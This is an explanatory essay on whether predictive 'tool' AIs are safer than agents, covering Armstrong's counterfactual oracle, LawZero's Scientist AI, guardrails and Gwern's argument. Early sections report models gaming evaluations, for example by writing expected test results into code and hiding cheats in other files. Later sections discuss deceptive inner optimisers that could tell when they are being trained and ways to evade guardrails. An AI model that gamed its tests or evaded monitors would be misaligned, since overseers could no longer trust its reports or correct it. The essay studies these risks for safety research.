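A commenter pointed out that arithmetic also carries over to many environments, and it is not reward-seeking. Varied training might mostly produce wider competence, which is why developers use it. But if varied training does encourage reward-seeking, that complicates the proposal to build general tools, because a general adviser needs much more varied training than a system that only plans delivery routes.

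Current products show signs of the problem. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes models that routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test results directly into a program. It calls this misalignment "still somewhat incoherent" but says it increasingly resembles a motive to do well in training and evaluation. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, some users of Claude 3.7 Sonnet found that it had hidden such cheats in other files. But cheating doesn't prove that a model is seeking reward. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might learn to skip difficult tests without ever reasoning about its reward.

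### How much of this applies to a pure predictor

The o3 results apply most directly to chatbots and other tools trained with reinforcement learning. Even a model that can only give advice could choose advice it expects to score well over advice it expects to be right.

A pure predictor's training, by contrast, compares each prediction with a record that already exists, such as the next word of an old newspaper article. Flattering or otherwise influencing people can't change that record, so the predictor gets no benefit from it. Højmark and colleagues measured a rise in grader-following between earlier and later stages of reinforcement learning, so their result is not evidence that ordinary text prediction would produce the same thing.

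A predictor does share a different part of the problem, because it learns what the record will contain, which may not be the truth. If hospital records often list the diagnosis an insurer will pay for, a model that predicts them perfectly will repeat that bias. The user gets a wrong answer in both cases, but the predictor's error doesn't lead to an attempt to deceive.

Few current systems are pure in this sense. Many reach their answers through a long chain of written reasoning, which developers commonly train by rewarding correct final answers. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen the choice of each sentence in the chain, even if the user sees only a probability. Rewarding correct answers leaves less room for flattery than rewarding high human ratings. But o3 also learned largely from tasks with checkable results, and a model can learn to exploit flaws in the checker.

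### Predictions that make themselves true

Even a predictor with no goal of influencing its readers can change the world, because people act on its output. In Yudkowsky's example of the patient, a false statement caused a death. A prediction can also be self-fulfilling, which means it comes true because people read it and react. In some cases, a completely different prediction would have been just as accurate if the predictor had made that one instead.

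Suppose a bank has 1,000 depositors and enough cash to pay 300 of them today. On a normal day, about 50 withdraw their money. Every morning, an AI that everybody trusts publishes a forecast of the day's withdrawals. If the forecast is 300 or lower, about 50 people withdraw as usual. If it is higher, all 1,000 try to withdraw before the cash runs out.

| Published forecast | Depositors who try to withdraw | Error |
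|---|---|---|
| 50 | About 50 | Close to 0 |
| 200 | About 50 | About 150 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Either of two forecasts, 50 or 1,000, would come true if the AI published it. The bank would survive under the first and fail under the second. The AI cannot choose between them on accuracy, so whatever does determine its choice also determines whether the bank survives.

A forecast of disaster might even be the more accurate one. Withdrawals on a calm day vary, perhaps from 40 to 60, so a forecast of 50 is usually wrong by a few. In a bank run, there are exactly 1,000 withdrawals. A program that searched for the forecast with the smallest expected error would therefore announce the run, even if it placed no value on the bank's collapse.

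The same thing could happen without any such search. A company might test ten versions of a forecasting model in ten towns, keep the most accurate and make new versions from it. A version that predicts a run gets a perfect score. If the company looks only at accuracy, all its models may predict runs after a few rounds, although none calculates its own influence. Across many subjects, the process would favour models whose forecasts push the world towards whatever is easiest to predict. That is a goal by Bengio and colleagues' definition, since the models favour some states of the world over others.

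Training only on old records removes this pressure, because those events happened before the model made any forecast. But a well-trained predictor still has two correct answers when asked how many people will withdraw after reading its forecast, and which one it gives may depend on some accident of its training data.

### An oracle that earns nothing from its readers

Armstrong proposed a design called the counterfactual oracle to deal with this. Its reward depends only on answers that nobody reads. After the oracle produces an answer, a random device seals it with a small probability, say 1 in 100. A machine later compares the sealed answer with what happened and assigns a reward for accuracy. Otherwise, people read the answer, and the oracle gets a fixed reward whatever it said.

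If *ε* is the chance that the answer stays sealed, the expected reward for an answer *a* is

*ε* × (expected accuracy of *a* when nobody reads it) + (1 − *ε*) × *c*,

where *c* is the fixed reward. The second part is the same for every answer. The oracle can therefore raise its expected reward only by predicting more accurately what will happen if nobody sees its prediction.

In the bank example, depositors would have no forecast to react to on a sealed day, so about 50 would withdraw. A forecast of 1,000 would be wrong by about 950, and the best answer is 50. Nothing in the oracle's input shows whether people will read its answer, so it gives the same forecast every day, and depositors who read it stay calm.

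The forecast describes what would happen without the forecast, which is often not what the user needs to know. An oracle might predict that a flood will injure 400 people tonight. If the town publishes this and everyone leaves, nobody gets hurt. The warning was useful, but it was wrong about what happened. To find out how many injuries to expect after the warning, the town would have to estimate people's reactions some other way, and that estimate could bring back the problem of self-fulfilling predictions.

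The answer also has to stay sealed when people need it most. If officials opened it during an emergency, the oracle's reward would again depend on its effect on readers. With *ε* at 1 in 100, a town that asked about floods every night would go without an answer on three or four nights a year. A smaller *ε* withholds fewer answers but slows learning. At 1 in 100, the developers need about 10,000 questions to get 100 scored answers.

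Somebody must also be able to determine the right answer without using the oracle's answer. This is possible for tomorrow's weather or next month's prices, but a forecast for 2050 can't be rewarded until 2050, which is too late to be useful in training. Plans are harder still, because nobody follows a sealed plan, so nobody learns whether it would have worked. No machine can privately test a plan for ending a war, though an automated laboratory could test a sealed recipe for a protein.

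Sealing one oracle's answer can fail to prevent a self-fulfilling forecast if another oracle's answer is published. If the bank's oracle stays sealed while a second oracle publishes a forecast of 1,000, the run happens anyway, and the sealed answer earns full reward if it also predicted a run. Two oracles that both expected this could both forecast a run without communicating. To prevent this, the random device would have to seal all the oracles' answers at once.

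The design also assumes that the oracle ends up pursuing the reward its developers set. An inner optimiser with a different goal might accept a 1% chance of a poor score in return for a 99% chance of influencing its readers.

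## Can a powerful predictor be trained to have no goals?

Armstrong's oracle still seeks a reward, even though its readers cannot affect that reward. The Scientist AI is meant to be a predictor that gains nothing from any answer. Bengio and colleagues proposed it in February 2025, describing two components without equations. One generates theories that might explain the data, and the other uses them to answer questions with probabilities. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, from July 2026, turns the plan into a formal design and proves a theorem about its safety. Most of its authors work at LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that Bengio launched in June 2025 to build the system.

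### Following one sentence through the system

Suppose a pharmacist called Ruth Cole writes in a newsletter in March 2019, "Velorin shortens colds." An ordinary language model would learn from this to write similar sentences. The Scientist AI would first turn the sentence into a record, "Ruth Cole wrote in a newsletter in March 2019 that Velorin shortens colds," which is true even if the drug doesn't work.

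The paper calls this step contextualisation and such a record a communication act. Nearly all text would become communication acts. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proved statements would enter the data as plain facts. The method can also handle sentences that are neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", because it is a fact that somebody said them. A story in which an AI pleads to stay switched on becomes a record that somebody wrote it. The predictor then has to explain why a person would write the story, instead of learning to continue it in the AI's voice.

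The claim inside Cole's record, that Velorin shortens colds, becomes a hidden variable. Nobody has observed directly whether it is true, but its truth might help to explain what Cole and other people wrote. Suppose the predictor starts by giving the claim a probability of 20%. Cole works for the manufacturer, so she would write her sentence with a probability of 90% if the claim were true and 60% if it were false. By Bayes' rule, her record raises the probability of the claim to

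(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27%.

Measurements from a clinical trial would be much stronger evidence. If the results are 14 times as likely with a working drug as with a useless one, the odds that the drug works rise from 0.375 to 5.25, which is a probability of 84%.

The predictor can also estimate how likely Cole is to recommend Velorin tomorrow, which might be 95%. A model that only imitates people has no separate way to estimate whether they are right.

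The plain form "Velorin shortens colds" would rarely appear in the data outside mathematics and science, so the predictor might not learn to use it properly. The design therefore requires the predictor to consider whether a claim is true every time a record reports someone making it. This gives it practice on every subject, but mostly without telling it which claims are true. According to the paper, the predictor should still learn the ordinary meaning of "true", because a single fact can be a simple explanation for many reports, in different languages and from people who disagree. That is plausible for a drug that scientists can test, but less certain for a myth that everyone repeats and nobody has tested, because "people believe this" may explain the records just as well.

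Contextualisation is also still a list of requirements, not a finished method. If it wrongly labelled an advertisement as a measurement, the predictor would take the advertisement as fact. The design rules out starting from an existing language model, which has already learned to imitate. However, the paper suggests that retraining one could give early evidence about the method.

### The Bayesian target and the Explainer

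The 84% in the example is a posterior, the probability of a claim after taking the evidence into account. In the paper's notation, the ideal answer to a question *y* in a context *x* is

*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ),

where *D*ₙ is the set of *n* records and *P*₀ is the prior, the probabilities before any records. To calculate it exactly, a computer would consider every possible causal model, meaning every program that describes how some events produce others. It would favour short programs at the start, give more weight to those that explain the records well, and average their predictions.

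No computer can calculate the exact posterior, so a neural network has to approximate it. Training minimises a loss that is zero only if every answer matches the posterior. Some mistakes are detectable without knowing the posterior. If the network gives a 50% chance of rain, a 50% chance of wind if it rains, and a 40% chance of both, at least one number is wrong, because the first two imply a 25% chance of both. Training can reduce such contradictions, but how to approximate the whole posterior efficiently remains an open problem.

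The posterior depends only on the prior and the records, so no preference about the future can affect it. This is what Bengio and colleagues mean by honesty. An honest answer can still be wrong, for example if the records are misleading. They also hope that more computing power will make the system safer, because it would bring the network closer to a single correct target.

For hard questions, a second trained model called the Explainer generates hidden statements that might matter. For Velorin, it might generate "The patients did not know which pill they were taking." If the predictor gives that statement a probability of 75%, and gives the drug a 90% chance of working if the statement is true and 66% if it is false, the combined answer is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.66 = 84%. In practice, the system would average over several sets of statements. A user can read the statements as reasons, but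 their probabilities come from the predictor.

Ordinary code then decides whether to release the answer, using the guardrail that compares the risk of a specified harm with and without the answer. The risk estimates come from the predictor itself, so if it consistently underestimated harm, the guardrail would be ineffective. The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is safe. If a doctor needs to know tonight whether two drugs can be combined, waiting may harm the patient. The paper leaves such cases for separate analysis.

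### Training without feedback from consequences

Consequence-invariant training is the part of the design meant to stop goals from forming. Training must never favour a predictor because of what its answers cause, whether those effects actually happen or someone only predicts or wants them. This rule applies to the objective, the updates to the network and the choice of checkpoint (a saved version of the network from some point in training).

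The rule forbids reinforcement learning from user ratings. It also forbids some practices that look like careful engineering, such as testing three checkpoints in hospitals for a month and keeping the one with the most accurate forecasts. As with the forecasting models tested in ten towns, that choice could favour a checkpoint that influences people. The developer may compare the checkpoints only on data fixed before training.

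The predictor may still learn to forecast what its answers would cause, but training does not reward it for causing one outcome rather than another. Developers may also record what happened after a release and add it to the data for a later training run like any other observation.

Even if the training algorithm ignores the consequences of a predictor's outputs, people could still select predictors based on those consequences between training runs. For example, customers might dislike the first version, and the developer might redesign the second to please them. This selection pressure would be much weaker than reinforcement learning, because a company releases only a few versions, while a training run makes a vast number of updates.

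The paper also gives a mathematical definition, based on symmetry. In its example, a marker moves one step left or right along a number line, and a published forecast affects the direction. If the predictor announces a 75% chance of moving right, the marker moves right 75% of the time. Any forecast from 25% to 75% is self-fulfilling. A predictor could therefore announce a 75% chance of moving right whenever the marker is left of 10, and a 25% chance whenever it is right of 10. All its forecasts would be accurate, and the marker would drift towards 10.

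Consequence-invariance rules out a predictor that steers the marker to 10 from every starting position. If left and right are equally likely beforehand, swapping them everywhere should swap the predictor's answers too. A predictor that pulls the marker towards 10 from some positions would therefore have to pull it equally towards −10 from the mirror-image positions.

But the predictor could still steer towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many such symmetries exist and whether the predictor's language can express them, and the paper does not analyse this. Real outcomes such as war and peace are not mirror images of each other. The definition is also hard to test from a predictor's answers alone, so the developer would have to show that the training method satisfies it.

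### The safety bound

A predictor trained this way could still become dangerous by accident, but Theorem 5.26 limits the chance of that. People first choose a harm, such as the system escaping human control. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of that harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. The increase is calculated using the ideal posterior, so the theorem covers only harm that somebody could anticipate from the data.

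The theorem then sorts predictors into bands with nearly equal loss. One band might contain every predictor with a loss between 0.50 and 0.51. The bound is

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell.

*R*_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks' weights are random. *C*_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within any band. The table shows the calculation for two invented cases.

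| | *R*_shell | *C*_bad | Bound on the chance of a dangerous predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training barely favours dangerous predictors | 1 in a trillion | 1,000 | 1 in a billion |
| Training strongly favours them | 1 in a trillion | 1 trillion | 100% |

Dangerous predictors are equally rare at the start in both cases. The first bound is reassuring, while the second gives no information, because no probability exceeds 100%.

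Before training, the dangerous share of each band is at most *R*_shell, and training multiplies that share by at most *C*_bad. Averaging over the bands proves the theorem. It is harder to show that the two numbers are small, and nobody can calculate either directly for a real system.

The argument for a small *C*_bad rests on the lack of feedback. A lock with ten digits has ten billion combinations, so a thief is very unlikely to guess the right one. If the lock clicks after each correct digit, the thief needs at most 100 tries. Reinforcement learning can provide similar feedback by rewarding a predictor that comes slightly closer to some outcome. Consequence-invariant training removes this feedback. But a property that training does reward, such as coherence, might happen to be more common among dangerous predictors. The paper argues, but does not prove, that this is unlikely to have a large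 effect.

According to the paper, *R*_shell should be small because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. Its example is a predictor used as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To seriously harm 100 users, the predictor might have to wrongly approve 100 critical messages to each of them. If it has a 1% chance of making each mistake and the mistakes are independent, the chance that it makes all 10,000 is 10^−20,000.

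This figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that the mistakes are independent. A network uses many of the same weights to answer similar questions, so its mistakes on them are often correlated. If the predictor misunderstood how constant reassurance affects vulnerable people, that one misunderstanding could cause all 10,000 mistakes, and the chance might be nearer 1%. The paper offers its figure only as an illustration and notes that the theorem does not assume independence. According to the paper, a misunderstanding this broad should conflict with other evidence and raise the loss, but whether it does depends on how much of the data concerns vulnerable people.

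An appendix gives a geometric version of the argument, in which a predictor's errors form an arrow in a space with one dimension for each question. With a million questions, of which 10,000 matter for safety, an arrow pointing in a random direction has, on average, 1% of its squared length in those 10,000 dimensions. If a predictor is dangerous only when this percentage reaches 2%, the appendix's formula puts the share of directions that are dangerous below 10^−849. According to the paper, this advantage can disappear if dangerous errors lie in directions that hardly affect the loss, because training would not reduce them.

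Experiments could refute a claim that *R*_shell is small, but could hardly confirm it. Researchers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding several would count strongly against the claim. Finding none among 1,000 predictors drawn at random from a band would show, with 95% confidence, only that the dangerous share was below about 0.3%.

### What the paper proves

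The paper uses "theorem" and "proposition" only for results that follow from its definitions and requirements. The main parts of the argument differ in how firmly they are established.

| Part of the case | Standing |
|---|---|
| The ideal posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most *C*_bad × *R*_shell | Proved, given a finite *C*_bad |
| Confident mistakes become rare with more computation | Proved, if the network approaches the posterior on the questions people ask |
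| The predictor learns the intended meaning of factual statements | Argued |
| *C*_bad and *R*_shell are small | Argued |
| The ideal posterior would itself be safe behind the guardrail | Assumed, and to be checked for each use |

The last row matters because a series of individually acceptable answers can add up to an unacceptable risk, even if every probability is honest.

For readers who doubt that *C*_bad is small, the paper offers a simpler argument that does not use *C*_bad. With unlimited computing power, the network would approach the posterior, so if the posterior is safe with the guardrail in place, the network would be too. But no real network reaches that limit.

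### Inner optimisers and unspoken knowledge

An inner optimiser, a process inside the network that searches for ways to achieve some goal, might survive all these precautions. According to the paper, it would still have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way, so it is already counted in the bound as a dangerous predictor. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long plan harder to carry out. But if training somehow made inner optimisers common, *C*_bad would be large and the bound would no longer help. The theorem therefore makes the worry about inner optimisers precise, but any answer to it has to come from the informal argument.

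A network may also contain knowledge that its answers don't reveal. For example, it might have learned to distinguish poisonous proteins from harmless ones and still label a poisonous one safe. Researchers call the problem of extracting such knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge."

The Scientist AI partly addresses this by expressing its reasoning as statements. If the Explainer generates the statement "The protein damages nerve cells", the predictor must assign it a probability consistent with its other answers. Reporting the protein as safe while assigning a high probability to nerve damage would raise the loss. This makes deception harder when each step of an argument is a sentence that people can question.

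The reply does not cover knowledge that nobody has words for. The network might recognise the poison by a pattern that the Explainer cannot express in any statement. The paper acknowledges that the problem is only partly solved and otherwise relies on the argument that coordinated errors are rare.

### Forecasts that change what happens

The 2025 proposal dealt with self-fulfilling predictions much as Armstrong had, by having the system forecast a world in which it does not exist or has no influence. In the newer design, the system instead forecasts what would happen if it released each possible answer.

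In the bank example, a forecast of a calm day and a forecast of a run would each come true. The scaffold identifies both consistent answers and chooses between them by a written rule. If the rule is to pick the answer with less predicted harm, for example, it would forecast a calm day. If no answer is consistent, it can choose the one that comes closest to being so.

This is more useful than predicting what would happen if no forecast were published. A town could learn that a flood will injure 400 people without a warning and five with one. But the rule for choosing between the options is a goal, and somebody has to write it. People can read and debate a rule written in ordinary code much more easily than a preference hidden in a network's weights.

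### Limited data and computing power

Real systems have limited data and computing power, so the predictor will make mistakes. The paper argues that limited resources do not create a reward for steering the world, and that developers can allow for mistakes with a safety margin. If a guardrail should block anything with more than a 5% chance of harm, and the predictor's estimates may be wrong by up to two percentage points, the guardrail can block anything with an estimated chance above 3%. The safety margin requires a reliable estimate of the error, and it also blocks some harmless answers.

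The paper's main concern is confident mistakes. Under one of its definitions, the predictor fails if it assigns a claim a probability above 95% when the posterior probability is below 90%. More training should make such failures rare on the questions people usually ask, but they could remain common on unusual ones, such as how a new kind of weapon would work.

More computing power also cannot supply missing evidence. If nothing in the data suggests that a new chemical is toxic, even a perfect posterior may rate it as safe. The paper treats such honest mistakes as outside its safety argument, along with several other problems:

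- People may deliberately misuse a predictor that answers honestly.
- Attackers may ask misleading questions, hide instructions in text or corrupt the data.
- Someone may design the prior or choose the records so that the posterior itself leads to harm.
- Several predictors may interact in ways that make them unsafe together.
- Agents built on top of the predictor may be unsafe.

The paper also leaves people to choose which harms to guard against. According to the paper, a definition of harm that could withstand a powerful system searching for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. The guardrail can use a weaker definition because the predictor is not supposed to search for loopholes, though an agent it supervises might.

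### Can a predictor guard an agent?

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) criticise the use of a Scientist AI as a guardrail. They assume, as cryptography often does, that nobody can do a certain kind of calculation quickly. From this they prove that for any language model there is a second model that gives harmful answers which no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's answers. This holds even for a filter with more computing power than the model.

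The models in the proof are artificial, as Ball and colleagues partly concede. They reply that attackers have exploited artificial-looking weaknesses before, citing a 2016 theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Their result is compatible with Theorem 5.26, which covers only harm that can be predicted from the posterior. Still, it limits what a guardrail can guarantee. A guardrail could block every answer it could not assess, but it would then also block harmless answers that it cannot distinguish from harmful ones.

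Bengio and colleagues accept that a guardrail must be as intelligent as the agent it checks. In a second criticism, which doesn't depend on cryptography, Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then use the untrusted agent, since the trusted system has similar abilities and probably costs about as much to run. The agent may still save work, because judging a proposed action can be easier than finding a good one. How much it saves depends on how well a predictor can compete with agents on hard tasks.

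Ball and colleagues also think that people can judge some actions only by carrying them out. For those actions, a guardrail would have to guess or let the agent try them somewhere safe. *AI Safety* similarly treats the predictor as one of several overlapping protections, alongside independent verification and controls on the whole system.

### LawZero's experiment and the move towards guarding agents

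The case for the Scientist AI is still almost entirely theoretical. *Safety from Honesty* reports no experiments and leaves tests of its main assumptions to future work. LawZero's research page lists one experiment, which used ordinary language models. The researchers altered a model's internal activity while it read one of several sentences, by switching off some of the signals or adding random noise. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed, or which method they had used.

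The models came from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families and had 8 billion to 32 billion parameters. All of them could easily find the disturbed sentence, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples to tell the two kinds of disturbance apart. One Qwen model could do this to some extent without examples, and did better when the disturbance was stronger.

Developers sometimes switch off signals during training or add noise when a model is in use. A model might therefore be able to tell when it is being trained, which a deceptive inner optimiser would need to know. The experiment makes that worry more concrete but does not test whether the Scientist AI's training prevents the problem. A more direct test would train two similar models, one with the new method and one without, and compare their honesty and accuracy.

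LawZero now has much more money for such work. It began with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that the Canadian government signed a letter of intent in February 2026, when LawZero hoped to grow to more than 200 staff. On 16 September, Canada and Germany announced joint funding of up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026).

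*Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) reports that LawZero will use the money for more researchers, an office in Berlin and its own computing infrastructure in Canada. LawZero says it chose to be a non-profit to protect itself from market and government pressure. Public money removes the need to sell a product quickly, but it also makes two governments important to LawZero's future.

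The 2025 proposal listed three uses: helping scientists, guarding against unsafe agents, and helping people build more intelligent AI safely. LawZero's research page still includes scientific work but lists guardrails and oversight for agents first. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes the system as built to watch, judge and block models that companies already run.

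The move makes practical sense, because companies already use agents and a guardrail could reduce the harm they do. But it changes what the project offers as an alternative to agents. A scientist who asks the predictor which experiment to run still makes the decision and acts on it. When the predictor checks a coding agent's commands, the agent acts and software controls which commands run. *Safety from Honesty* acknowledges that the combined system may be an agent even if its predictor is not.

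## Does high capability require an autonomous agent?

A predictor is worth using as a scientist or a guardrail only if it can keep up with agents on hard questions. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argues that a tool probably can't. He accepts the usual argument that agents get more done, but also makes the less obvious claim that they think better, because learning and reasoning involve many decisions.

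Some of these decisions occur inside a single calculation. A network that translates a long sentence can use an attention mechanism, which gives more weight to the words that matter most for the next word of the translation. Other networks vary how long they work on each problem. Their developers have to add a small penalty for every extra step, because a network trained only to avoid errors would spend as long as possible on every problem. Other decisions come up during training, such as which examples to use next and how much to change the network after each one. Gwern argues that a system that learns to make these choices well will get more from the same data and computing power than one that follows steps fixed in advance.

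### Learning from chosen questions

The gain is easiest to calculate in active learning, where the learner chooses which examples to get answers for. For example, a food laboratory might want to know how much preservative stops mould. Doses run from 0 to 1, and mould grows at every dose below some threshold and at none above it.

If the laboratory tests *n* doses at random, neighbouring doses are about 1/*n* apart on average. The threshold must lie between the highest dose that failed and the lowest that worked, so finding it to within 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 tests.

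A learner that picks its doses would start at 0.5. If mould grows there, the threshold is higher, so the learner tries 0.75 next. Each test halves the interval that contains the threshold. Since 2^10 is 1,024, ten tests are enough to locate it to within a thousandth. In general, random testing needs about 1/*ε* tests for a precision of *ε*, and chosen testing needs about log₂(1/*ε*). For a precision of one in a million, that is about a million tests compared with about 20.

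Random testing is wasteful because most of the results are predictable. After 100 random tests, the uncertain interval covers only about 2% of the line, so around 98 of the next 100 tests will add no information. Gwern cites a 2010 survey by Burr Settles that reports the same improvement, from 1/*ε* to log(1/*ε*), for a toy problem.

The method tolerates some errors. If each test gives the wrong result 10% of the time, the laboratory can run every test five times and use the majority result. It then needs 50 tests instead of ten, and there is about an 8% chance that at least one majority result is wrong.

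But the large reduction in tests depends on finding tests that rule out half the possibilities. If the preservative worked only within a band 0.001 wide, nearly every test would show mould and rule out only a tiny part of the dose range. A learner that chose its doses might still need about 1,000 tests to find the band. Many scientific searches probably fall between these extremes.

The ten-test method also doesn't need an autonomous agent. A program can suggest the next dose and a technician can run the test, much as Karnofsky's planner was supposed to suggest what data to collect. Choosing tests well makes human approval easier, because the technician has ten tests to consider instead of 1,000. Nobody could approve each use of an attention mechanism in the same way, but those choices are made and used entirely inside the computer.

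### An agent can decline to act

Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can choose to take no action except answering. It can therefore match the tool's results when acting doesn't help, and do better when it does.

In symbols, let *T* be the set of all the ways a tool could behave, *A* the larger set of ways an agent could behave, and *V* a measure of performance. Since *A* contains everything in *T*,

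max *V* over *A* ≥ max *V* over *T*.

Gwern sets two conditions. The agent needs enough data to learn when not to act, and it needs to operate long enough to make up for what it loses by trying things out.

A made-up example shows why the second condition matters. A tool answers 90% of questions correctly from memory. An agent has the same memory but can search the web before answering. Searching raises its accuracy to 95% on recent events, which make up half the questions, and lowers it to 60% on the other half, where the web is full of false claims. The ideal agent searches only when asked about recent events and gets 92.5% right overall.

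The agent starts without this information, so it runs a search for each of its first 200 questions. It gets 155 right, while the tool gets 180. After that, the agent gets 2.5 more right than the tool per 100 questions, so it needs another 1,000 questions to close the 25-answer gap. The agent is the worse choice for anyone with fewer than 1,200 questions.

The proof also compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and developers may not find either. Agents have a larger set of possible behaviours, which is harder to search. In 2023, AutoGPT could in principle have matched a person's conversation with GPT-4 by answering and stopping, but it often got stuck in loops.

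The proof also doesn't show how large the advantage is. Gwern acknowledges that someone could accept the proof and still believe that tools and agents are equally intelligent. The proof doesn't address safety either. By the same reasoning, the worst thing an agent can do is at least as bad as the worst thing a tool can do, since an agent can do everything a tool can and more.

### From AlphaGo to reasoning models

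Gwern's best-known evidence is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo was first trained only to predict the next move in a collection of games between people. It then played against itself, and training favoured the moves that led to wins. By Gwern's account, self-play took it from professional to superhuman level, partly because it could explore positions that never came up in the human games.

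Experts avoid terrible moves, so a program that learns only from records of their games doesn't see how to respond to one, and may respond badly. That leads to a position even less like the ones it learned from, where it makes further mistakes. Suppose a program has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, and every move after that is also bad. It will make about half a bad move on average in 10 steps but about two in 20, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the number of bad moves. A program that practises will run into its own mistakes and learn to recover from them.

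Practice matters even more when success is rare. Gwern's example is a robot arm that has to grip an object. If a grip takes ten correct movements in a row and each has a 10% chance of happening at random, only one random attempt in ten billion will succeed. A recording of random attempts would almost certainly contain no successful grip for a predictor to learn from. An agent can work towards a grip by repeating its most promising attempt with small changes.

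AlphaGo is weaker evidence that a capable system needs autonomy when it is used. It practiced only in simulated games, where a bad move did no harm. In the match against Lee, a member of DeepMind's team placed the stones on the board for it. AlphaGo learned as an agent and then worked much like a tool, since it only named moves. It still had a goal by Bengio and colleagues' definition, because it preferred winning to losing.

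The reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 learn in a similar way, from rewards for correct final answers. They learn which approach to try first, when to check a step and when to abandon an idea. Such a model may output only text, but it still makes the choices inside a computation that Gwern had in mind.

Epoch AI found that progress in mathematics and programming sped up around the release of the first reasoning models, which fits his argument. This evidence is based only on timing, but in both subjects a computer can check the answer, as it can in Go.

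It is less clear how much of the ability is new. A model that has only learned to predict text might solve a hard problem in one attempt out of 100. Given 200 attempts, it would have an 87% chance of solving it at least once. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate to one attempt in two, it has not necessarily taught the model to do anything it could not do before. The higher success rate still matters a great deal to a user who can't tell which of the 200 answers is right.

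Reasoning models therefore support Gwern's view of training more than his view of how people should use the trained model. A developer can offer a reasoning model only to answer questions. But the same kind of training made later versions of o3 more responsive to what they believed the grader rewarded, so leaving out the ability to act doesn't remove every risk that comes with the extra skill.

### How AI solved some famous problems in 2026

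Several mathematical results from 2026 show what question-answerers and agents can each achieve. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought this number could grow only slightly faster than *n*, as it does for points in a suitable square grid. The model proved that for infinitely many values of *n* there are arrangements with at least *n*^(1+*δ*) such pairs, where *δ* is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that *δ* can be 0.014.

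The model was close to a question-answerer. OpenAI describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model, with no scaffold for searching through proof strategies and no special training for mathematics. The company gave it a collection of Erdős's problems, and it produced a proof for this one. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a paper explaining it.

OpenAI used a very different system in September on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 autonomous agents, directed by the company's mathematicians, found a singularity in the equations. This means that a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

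OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. They found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and another model took 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean. The agents sent 2.7 million messages on this problem, or more than eight per second, so nobody could have approved each one.

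People did choose the general direction. They assigned some groups to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. Later they had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

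Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculated in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that all the text the agents wrote for every problem they tried would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes made up a little over 40% of the text, or about $6.5 million at that price.

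The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, by Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, involved much closer human guidance. In Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (2026), the mathematician Steven Strogatz describes the pair as "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge directed the search, starting in a simpler area of mathematics and then moving to one where he could try combining two ideas. He says Claude made an important suggestion near the end.

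| Result | How the AI worked | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős's unit distance conjecture, May | One reasoning model answered a set question | Chose the problems and checked the proof |
| Navier–Stokes, September | About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours | Divided up the work, moved agents and passed on ideas |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Claude worked with a mathematician | Guided the search |

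The last row probably understates the automation. The Riemann proof contains about 17 million lines of Lean. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks this is more Lean than people have ever written. Nobody could have copied that much code by hand between a chat window and the proof checker, so a program almost certainly ran the checker, returned the errors to the model and asked for corrections. This is a long agent loop with a very narrow job.

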